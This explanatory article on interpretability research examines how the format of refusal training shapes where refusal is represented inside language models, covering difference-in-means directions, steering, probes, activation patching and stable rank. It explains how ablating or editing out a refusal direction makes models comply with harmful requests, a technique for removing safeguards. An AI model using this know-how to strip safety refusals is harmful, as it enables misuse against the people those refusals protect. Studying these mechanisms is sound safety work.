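# How the output format of a trained behavior shapes where it is represented inside a language model

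## What it means for a trained behavior to have a place inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, which gives it general knowledge and fluency, and then on a much smaller set of example conversations. This second round, called fine-tuning, produces most of the model's conversational habits, which can include refusing to help with crimes, flattering the user, or talking like a particular character.

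Example conversations vary in form as well as content. A refusal can be one sentence or three paragraphs long, it can give reasons before the verdict, after it, or not at all, and thousands of refusals can open with the same two words. Developers want the same behavior in all these cases, but each format trains the model to produce different text, so the network may represent the behavior differently. Researchers can check this in open models, which they can download to record and alter every number the model computes. Most of this work concerns refusal, which is easy to provoke and recognize.

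### How a transformer produces a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream, and its value at a given layer an activation. OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model, has 16 layers, and each activation is a list of 2,048 numbers. Larger models can have 80 layers or more.

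A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another: a head at the end of a prompt can bring forward something that an earlier layer computed at the word "phishing". An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to its original size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, associate these blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

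$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same activation after the attention heads have added their output. Because components add to the stream rather than overwrite it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it. For the same reason, a researcher can split any activation into the contributions of the components before it.

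After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own vector in that matrix, and the more closely the activation lines up with that vector, the higher the token's score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a refusal of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. The first word of the refusal comes from the activation at the end of the prompt, before any of the refusal has been written.

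Fine-tuning changes the weights, which are the numbers in the matrices of all these components. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write out the standard quantity that it lowers, for a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$:

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the response's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the response's earlier tokens. The sum is large when the model assigns the example a low probability. The training program computes how each weight affects the sum, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch. The formula scores only particular tokens in a particular order, and a general tendency to refuse forms as a side effect of making those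 tokens more probable.

### A disposition and its format

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, including prompts outside the training set. The output format is how a response expresses the disposition: its length, the order of reasons and verdict, and how fixed the wording is.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of refusing a user who asks for the best ways to spoof email addresses in a phishing attack. Ordinary chat models give a stock refusal that opens with "I cannot provide" or "I'm sorry, but I can't". An extended refusal opens with a neutral paragraph on what email spoofing is, which gives no sign that a refusal is coming. The model then declines and explains that phishing leads to identity theft and financial loss.

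A model can also write out what the user wants and who could get hurt before it declines, perhaps in a single line. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples where written reasoning precedes the safety decision. The reasoning need not come from whoever wrote the reply. For *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on psychologically informed refusals, a large model generated the reasoning afterwards from the request and a human-crafted response. The training loss then covered both the reasoning and the response.

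All of these answers withhold the phishing advice, so they express the same disposition on this prompt. But they have little in common as targets for the loss function. The stock refusal trains the activation at the end of the prompt to produce "I", the extended refusal trains it to produce "Email", and the reasoned refusal trains it to produce the first word of its reasoning.

Format can also determine whether the disposition shows at all. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, even ones it mostly refused when they were open-ended.

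### Four senses of "where"

A claim that refusal is located somewhere in a model is vague unless it specifies the kind of location. Researchers use four kinds, and these do not have to match.

An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space. A behavior may become stronger or weaker as activations move along it. Researchers test this by steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or by directional ablation, which removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction. In this sense, a behavior is concentrated if one direction controls it and distributed if controlling it takes many.

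The number of directions needed to control a behavior can differ even between behaviors that produce similar text. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough to switch safety refusals on and off in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, although several distinct directions worked about equally well. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals unrelated to safety, such as when a model declines to explain nuclear fusion because it has been instructed to turn down every request.

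**Layers.** A behavior may depend on a few adjacent layers or on all of them. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights piece by piece from each of two safety-trained models into an untrained counterpart of the same architecture to see which pieces transferred refusal. They copied MLP weights in groups of four layers, at each step adding the group that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered models with 28 and 32 layers.

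**Components.** The same transplants let us compare MLP blocks with attention heads. In one pair, copying all the MLP weights restored refusal on 19 of 30 harmful prompts from one benchmark, while copying all the attention weights restored it on 5. The other comparisons also tended to favor the MLP weights. However, the samples are small and the effects are not additive. In five of the six searches, copying further MLP groups sometimes lowered refusal. The transplants also test only weights, and a weight in layer 8 can produce an activation that matters only in layer 20.

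**Token positions.** A behavior may depend on a few tokens of the response or on all of them. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the originals and found that they differed mainly in the probabilities of the first few response tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. When the researchers started the original Llama-2-7B's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of instructions that drew harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

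This last kind of place changes with the output format almost by construction. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learned to write an assessment of the conversation before making a decision. The change from training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards.

A behavior can be concentrated in one of these senses and distributed in another. After Nguyen and colleagues applied reasoning-augmented fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually from layer to layer, with no sharp peak, so the behavior looked distributed across layers. But when they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see which components change the output, a single MLP block in layer 31 dominated.

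### One direction in thirteen models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) prompted much of this work. It covers 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For each model, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. They did this at every layer, for each of the few formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. From the resulting directions, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusal on a separate set of harmful instructions, provided that adding it could cause refusal on harmless ones and that removing it otherwise changed little. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last token before the reply. Its layer varied between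 models; for example, it was layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

The main test used 100 new harmful instructions in ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment, disinformation and privacy. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Removing the chosen direction from the activations lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. The converse test added the direction while the models processed harmless instructions, which they then began to refuse. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Together, the tests show that the direction is both necessary for refusal and sufficient to cause it.

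Arditi and colleagues then made the removal permanent by editing the weights. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%, while the intact model complied with 7.0% when asked directly. The edit barely changed general ability. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9% to 79.8%. The results for Llama-2 depended more on the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The edited 7B model complied with 79.9% of requests without one, but with only 22.6% under its default one, which tells it at length to be safe. The same prompt hardly affected the edited Qwen models. Llama-2 may have had another way to refuse that did not depend on the removed direction.

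"One direction" is a claim only about the first sense of "where." The researchers removed the direction at every layer and token position, so the experiment could not show how many layers or positions refusal depends on. Success with one direction also does not show that it is the only cause of refusal. Barez and colleagues use this case to warn that other, undiscovered structures may also cause it.

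Still, it is odd that a request for malware and a request for a defamatory article share a direction. They have little in common as subjects, and a network with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room to handle them separately.

One possible explanation is that both are harmful. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and said that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. Later work is some evidence that harm isn't the whole explanation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm.

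The requests also draw similar replies. Each model family in the 2024 study usually opened its refusals with one of one or two phrases: "I cannot" for Gemma and both generations of Llama, "I'm sorry" for Yi, and "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" for Qwen. When the researchers ranked candidate directions, they measured refusal by the probability of the first token of those phrases, so the stock wording influenced which direction they selected. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only make the unembedding output the word "I".

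The precaution addresses the simplest version of the worry, but leaves open whether training repeatedly on the same opening caused the model to represent such different requests along a single direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes that direction as still unexplained, and argues from experiments on a one-billion-parameter model that repeated openings are part of the cause. If that is right, removing one direction should be less effective at stopping refusals in a model that learns to refuse in many different words.

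## How to tell a concentrated behavior from a distributed one

Suppose a researcher trains a model on varied refusals, removes its refusal direction, and finds that it still refuses. Refusal may depend on many directions in that model. But the researcher may also have estimated the direction badly, or other components may have made up for the loss. Separating these explanations takes several kinds of measurement.

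Difference-in-means, probes and stable rank describe the activations a model produces on its own. Steering, directional ablation and activation patching change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Only these interventions can show that the model uses what a researcher has found in its activations.

### Comparing averages

Difference-in-means is the subtraction that gave Arditi and colleagues their refusal direction. For $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless prompts, at layer $\ell$ and a chosen token position, it is

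$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_\ell(x_j^{\text{harmless}})$$

The length of $r_\ell$ is the distance between the two averages. The vector includes any consistent difference between the sets, so if the harmful prompts are also longer, $r_\ell$ partly reflects prompt length.

An average can also be computed when the individual examples disagree. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, steering worked better on the sets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

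The number of examples also affects how stable a vector is. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those computed from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But a stable vector may not be the only one that works. When the researchers used the same questions but changed the prompt format, for example by adding instructions or worked examples, the similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average they steered the model about equally well.

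### Adding and removing a direction

With strength $\alpha$, steering changes the activation to

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha r_\ell$$

If the direction controls the behavior, a larger $\alpha$ should produce more of it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this on multiple-choice questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They took the logit (the score before softmax) of the answer that shows the behavior and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They averaged this difference at each of seven values of $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to the averages, and called its slope the steerability. If the difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, steerability is 1.

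Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. On several of the 40 datasets the researchers tested, it pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the answer showing the behavior was labeled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors. So a vector that steers successfully may still encode something besides the intended behavior. Steering can also push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces. It can show that a direction is sufficient to cause a behavior, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

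Directional ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1, the operation is

$$\tilde h = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$$

The product $\hat r^\top h$ is how far the activation extends along the direction. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, ablation leaves $(0, 4)$. To ablate $k$ directions at once, Wang and colleagues use $\tilde h = (I - P_k)h$, where $P_k h$ is the part of the activation in the span of those directions.

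If the behavior disappears and the model otherwise works normally, the behavior depended on what the researcher removed. The second condition matters because a model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing. Wang and colleagues therefore count an ablation as successful only if the response is coherent and does not refuse.

### Reading a property with a probe

A linear probe learns a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ from labeled activations, and then estimates the probability that a new activation has some property:

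$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations contain information that predicts the label. Barez and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't show that the information affects behavior. The probe may have picked up something that correlates with the property, later layers may never use the property, and a sufficiently flexible probe can exploit noise.

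Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between the features a probe detects and the features that affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into many simpler features. They ranked these features by how closely each one aligned with an existing truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, so some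 of the probe-only features probably do matter.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, but steering the model slightly along the readout's direction had no consistent effect on behavior in two experimental conditions. In one of them, the model never answered truthfully without steering, so the test could detect only an increase in truthful answers.

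A failed probe does not show that the information is absent. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) attributes such failures to the probe or its training, and recommends first checking that the probe can find a known signal planted in the activations.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching can compare individual components, as well as layers and token positions. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's output with the saved one, and checks whether the model moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". If $S$ is the set of activations copied and $m$ is a score such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect is

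$$\Delta_S = m(\text{patched run}) - m(\text{unpatched run})$$

Researchers comparing output formats need to choose the score carefully. A common score for refusal, the probability of an opening such as "I cannot", would miss an extended refusal, which opens with neutral information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the score or the method for producing the contrasting run can change which components appear important.

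Copying activations from a run with the behavior into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If a behavior needs both component A and component B, restoring either one alone does nothing, but disrupting either one stops the behavior. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one works and disrupting either one does nothing. In that case, a researcher who only disrupts single components would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

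A late component can also look important because it passes on what earlier ones computed. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues patched a 32-layer model trained to reason before refusing, the MLP block in layer 31 dominated, but it may only pass on a refusal computed in earlier layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for three results together: patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new prompts.

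### Counting directions with stable rank

Stable rank measures how evenly a set of activations spreads over different directions. Labunets applies it to refusal by subtracting the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation and stacking the results as the rows of a matrix $M$. Any matrix has a list of singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far its rows collectively extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Stable rank is

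$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 4, which is the number of values above zero. Its stable rank is $(100 + 1 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.03$, because almost all of its squared magnitude lies along one direction. If the singular values are 5, 5, 5 and 5, the stable rank is $100/25 = 4$. In the one-billion-parameter model that Labunets studied, 60 harmful prompts gave stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

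The average row of this matrix is the difference-in-means direction. Labunets does not subtract this average, so if all harmful prompts shift the activations far in the same direction, the stable rank will be close to 1 even if the prompts also differ in many smaller ways.

Other measures can give a different impression of the same data. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts how many directions it takes to cover 80% of the variance in a set of activations. By this count, refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones need more directions than refusals of harmful requests. The count is more sensitive than stable rank to a long tail of small values. For example, singular values of 10, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 give a stable rank of only 1.8, but it takes four directions to cover 80% of the squared total.

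Neither number measures causal effect. Activations might vary most along directions that encode the topic of the request, while a direction with little variation controls whether the model refuses. Stable rank can therefore be high even when a single direction controls refusal.

### Why a behavior can survive ablation

An ablation can fail because the researcher removed the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues used three methods to extract directions from the same 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, K-means clustering and singular value decomposition found directions that controlled refusal effectively, but principal component analysis did not. That method subtracts the average difference before looking for directions, so it may discard the shift that the other two found.

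Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced averaging with an optimization that searches for a direction by its effect on the model's output. In many models, especially from the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large for a clean test. The optimized directions disturbed other abilities less, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ablating them did 40% less damage on average. A weak or messy result with a difference-in-means direction is therefore poor evidence that no single direction would work.

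Other components can also compensate for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates how to measure this. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct answer, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, so the ablation alone would understate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

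Researchers have usually described such components as backups that become active when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were active all along. They gave four models true or false statements to judge and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in the one or two neurons that contributed most to the answer. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it favors neither answer, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of a later direction $r$ to the correct answer followed a straight line:

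$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A direction with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. For example, if $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the direction contributes −2 in the intact model, which works against the correct answer, and +1 at $\lambda = 0$. It responds to its input by the same rule in both cases, so nothing has to switch on to produce the change. Of the 81 later directions the researchers tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. This proportion may be unusual, because the researchers chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity. They also did not test refusal.

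Both accounts imply that ablation can understate how much a behavior depends on one component. This is less of a problem for Arditi and colleagues' method, which removes the refusal direction at every layer so that later components cannot write it back. Any compensation would have to use a different direction. If the model still refuses, it has another way to produce refusals, though it may hardly have relied on it before the ablation.

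### How many directions does refusal have?

Arditi and colleagues called their single-direction result an "existence proof", and did not try to count how many directions could control refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues did try, and found whole regions of such directions. They looked for a set of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ whose mixtures all control refusal. These mixtures form a cone:

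$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

For every direction in the cone, adding more of it must make refusal more likely, and removing it must stop the model from refusing harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones intact. The weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, since a reversed direction would make refusal less likely.

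The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But when they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest ones performed worse as the number of dimensions grew, and this decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller models. The number of dimensions counted therefore depends on how weak a direction can be and still qualify.

Perpendicular directions can also interact. Removing one of them often changed how strongly another appeared in later layers, because those layers mix their inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer considered:

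$$\cos(h_\ell, v) = \cos(\tilde h_\ell^{\,(u\ \text{removed})}, v), \qquad \cos(h_\ell, u) = \cos(\tilde h_\ell^{\,(v\ \text{removed})}, u)$$

They found several refusal directions that roughly met this standard, though each tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed refusal further, and removing four or more suppressed it more than removing the difference-in-means direction alone. This is their best evidence that a single direction misses part of the mechanism.

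One limitation is that the search optimized all of the directions toward the same target responses, which had been produced by adding or removing the difference-in-means direction. The search may therefore have found many ways to reproduce one effect.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues asked a different question: what is the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control? Let $S(k)$ be the share of responses that change as intended and remain coherent when a researcher uses $k$ directions. A behavior is $t$-dimensionally steerable if, for both adding and removing,

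$$S(k+1) \ge S(k)\ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t)\ \text{ for } k \ge t$$

Control improves up to $t$ directions and then levels off. In tests with one, two, three and five directions, those beyond the first improved control of safety refusals very little, so refusals count as one-dimensional by this standard.

Even five directions did not reliably control instructed refusals, and the results differed between the two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of steering mostly leveled off at three directions, but removing the directions did not suppress refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing them affected refusal but also made many responses incoherent.

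The researchers extracted the directions for safety refusal and instructed refusal differently, so their results don't establish that instructed refusal is more distributed. For safety refusal, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts before the model had replied. For instructed refusal, they compared activations at the end of finished refusals and finished answers. The instructed-refusal directions may therefore represent having just refused, which may differ from being about to refuse.

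### Many directions, one control

The same model can have both a five-dimensional cone and one-dimensional control. For example, a model with three-dimensional activations might compute a refusal score by adding the first two numbers in the activation, and refuse whenever the score exceeds 4. A harmful request that produces the activation $(3, 3, 2)$ would score 6, so the model would refuse it.

Removing the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ leaves $(0, 3, 2)$, which lowers the score to 3 and stops the refusal. Removing $(0, 1, 0)$ has the same effect. Adding enough of either direction to a harmless request causes a refusal. The two directions are perpendicular, so removing one leaves the other unchanged, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights passes the same tests. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though its decision depends on a single number, the score. The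 score depends only on the component along $(1, 1, 0)$, so removing that direction lowers it to 0.

The same reasoning applies to representational independence, because two directions can have no effect on each other in the activations and still influence the same decision later in the model. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found could therefore be separate inputs to one refusal mechanism.

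Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general version of the argument. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in an activation change the output logits. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then for any steering vector $v$

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Infinitely many vectors then have the same effect as $v$. The argument is exact only for a linear model, but it holds approximately for small changes in a real one.

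Their experiments support a looser version. For five traits, including formality and politeness, they extracted steering vectors from two models by two methods. The paired vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet classifiers gave the steered texts similar scores. The scores could also be similar because neither vector changed a trait much. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, adding a perpendicular vector to the truthfulness vector shifted the next-token logits more than the truthfulness vector alone had. So two interventions can match on a coarse measure of behavior and still lead the model to choose different words. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, likewise found that distinct refusal directions acted as one shared control.

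This means that an output format can make a behavior's representation more varied without making its control more distributed. Training on many different refusals might add directions that all contribute to the same score. Stable rank would then rise, but removing one well-chosen direction would still stop refusals. There would be evidence that control has spread if removing even the best single direction, estimated afresh in each model, suppressed refusal less than before, while removing several together still worked and left the responses coherent.

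## How repeated opening words concentrate the training signal

Safety datasets are repetitive. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared about 100,000 responses from each of three safety collections with the same number of ordinary answers. In WildJailbreak, distinct two-token sequences made up only 4.8% of all two-token sequences, compared with 20.5% for ordinary answers. In the safety part of Tülu 3, a version of which was used to train the OLMo 2 models, the most frequent three-token sequence was "I'm sorry".

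Labunets attributes the shared refusal direction partly to refusals repeating the same opening words. The first token of a refusal is a training target, so when thousands of examples start with the same token, training pushes thousands of activations in nearly the same way. All the experiments behind this argument use OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct or earlier versions of it.

### What one opening token does to an activation

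Let $h$ be the final activation at the end of the prompt, and let $W$ be the unembedding matrix, with one column $w_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The logits are $o = W^\top h + b$, where $b$ is a fixed offset for each token, and the probabilities are $p = \mathrm{softmax}(o)$. If the training response begins with token $r$, the loss on that token is

$$\ell = -\log p_r = -o_r + \log \sum_k e^{o_k}$$

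The derivative of the second term with respect to $o_k$ is $p_k$. The first term contributes −1 for the target token and nothing for the others. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore $p - e_r$, where $e_r$ is a vector with 1 in the target's position and 0 everywhere else. Because the logits depend on $h$ through $W^\top$, the chain rule gives

$$g = \nabla_h \ell = W(p - e_r) = Wp - w_r$$

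Training moves against the gradient, so a step adds some of the target token's vector $w_r$ to the activation and subtracts some of $Wp$, the average of all token vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities.

Suppose the prompt asks for a phishing email, the target is "I", and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.2, "Email" 0.7 and "Sure" 0.1. Then the step is proportional to

$$0.8\,w_{\text{I}} - 0.7\,w_{\text{Email}} - 0.1\,w_{\text{Sure}}$$

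On a request for malware, the model might predict "Python" instead of "Email". The subtracted vector would change, but $w_{\text{I}}$ would remain. Over many prompts, the subtracted vectors point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, while $w_{\text{I}}$ accumulates. Training therefore applies a shared push to otherwise unrelated requests.

This reasoning depends on the model's existing predictions. If $Wp$ is large and points roughly the same way as $w_r$, it cancels much of the pull. This happens once the model has learned the opening. When "I" already has a probability of 0.99, the gradient is almost zero, so the pull is strongest early in refusal training.

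### Counting openings

Labunets measures the variety of the openings by stacking the target vectors $e_r$ of $N$ examples as the rows of a matrix $E_r$. Each row has a single 1, so two different columns never have a 1 in the same row, and $E_r^\top E_r$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the counts $c_k$ of each opening token. The singular values of $E_r$ are the square roots of those counts. Their squares add up to $N$, and the largest square is the count of the commonest opening, so the stable rank is

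$$\mathrm{sr}(E_r) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the commonest opening}}$$

For 80 refusals, the formula gives these values:

| First tokens of the 80 refusals | Share of the commonest | Stable rank of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| All "I" | 100% | 1 |
| 60 "I", 20 "Sorry" | 75% | 1.33 |
| 60 "I", 20 all different | 75% | 1.33 |
| 16 openings, 5 refusals each | 6.25% | 16 |

The third row has 21 different openings, but its stable rank is no higher than that of the second row, which has two. Adding a few refusals with unusual openings to a dataset where most begin with "I" therefore barely changes the stable rank. Varying the words after the first token doesn't help either, because "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "I understand, but" all count as the same opening.

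### Why activations spread far less than targets

The stable rank of the targets can reach 16, but the gradients also contain the model's predictions. Stacking those as the rows of a matrix $P$, the gradients at the last layer are

$$G = (P - E_r)W^\top$$

To see how this affects varied targets, Labunets took 80 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to which the model's own refusals began with "I". Each prompt got a new target, drawn at random from a pool of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 short refusal phrases with different first tokens. Labunets kept the weights frozen and measured which way training would push the model.

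The stable rank of the targets rose with the size of the pool. At the last layer, the stable rank of the gradients also rose but soon leveled off. Labunets attributes the leveling off to $P$, which was constant because the model was about to write "I" in every case.

An idealized version shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 1 on every prompt, and the targets are $m$ other openings in equal numbers. Every row of $P - E_r$ then has +1 in the column for "I" and −1 in the column for its target. The squared entries add up to $2N$, and the largest squared singular value is $N + N/m$, so

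$$\mathrm{sr}(P - E_r) = \frac{2}{1 + 1/m}$$

With 16 openings this is 1.88, and it stays below 2 however many openings there are, because every example has a different word to learn but the same word to unlearn. This limit comes partly from testing a finished model. Before refusal training, the model would predict different first words for different prompts, so the rows would have less in common.

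Multiplying by $W^\top$ changes the gradients again. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that this step removes between 95% and 99% of the length of the gradient on the logits in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. This happens because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has dimensions. The paper argues that this compression slows training. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) confirms the compression but finds no good evidence that it does harm, since the part of the gradient that never reaches the activation still trains the unembedding.

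Varied refusal targets need not produce equally varied activations. But the bottleneck alone cannot explain the low stable rank, because an activation of 2,048 numbers has ample room for 16 perpendicular directions.

### From the last layer back to layer 7

In OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, ablation works best with directions estimated at layers 7 to 10. If first words shape the refusal direction, their influence has to pass back through about half the network.

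Backpropagation carries a gradient from one layer to the previous one by multiplying it by a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. If all prompts had the same Jacobian, with condition number $\kappa$ (its greatest stretch divided by its smallest), the stable rank could grow or shrink by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$. In a real transformer each prompt has its own Jacobian, since attention depends on the prompt. Labunets therefore fitted a single map from the layer-15 gradients to the layer-7 gradients of all 80 prompts with the 16-phrase pool. The fitted gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the real ones, so the prompts share much of the relationship, but not all of it. The map's condition number was 15.4, which gives a maximum factor of about 238, too loose a bound to be useful for stable ranks between 1 and 5.

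Across the nine pool sizes, the stable rank of the gradients at layer 7 averaged 2.27 times that at layer 15, with ratios ranging from 1.93 to 2.47. A second frozen-model experiment, which used different prompts in each setting, gave an average ratio of 2.16.

This doubling also occurred when the pool held only one phrase, so varied openings did not cause it. The reported ratios imply that the stable rank at layer 7 was about 1.9 in that case, even though all 80 targets were identical. The prompts must have produced that spread, presumably because each prompt's Jacobian turns the same push in a slightly different direction.

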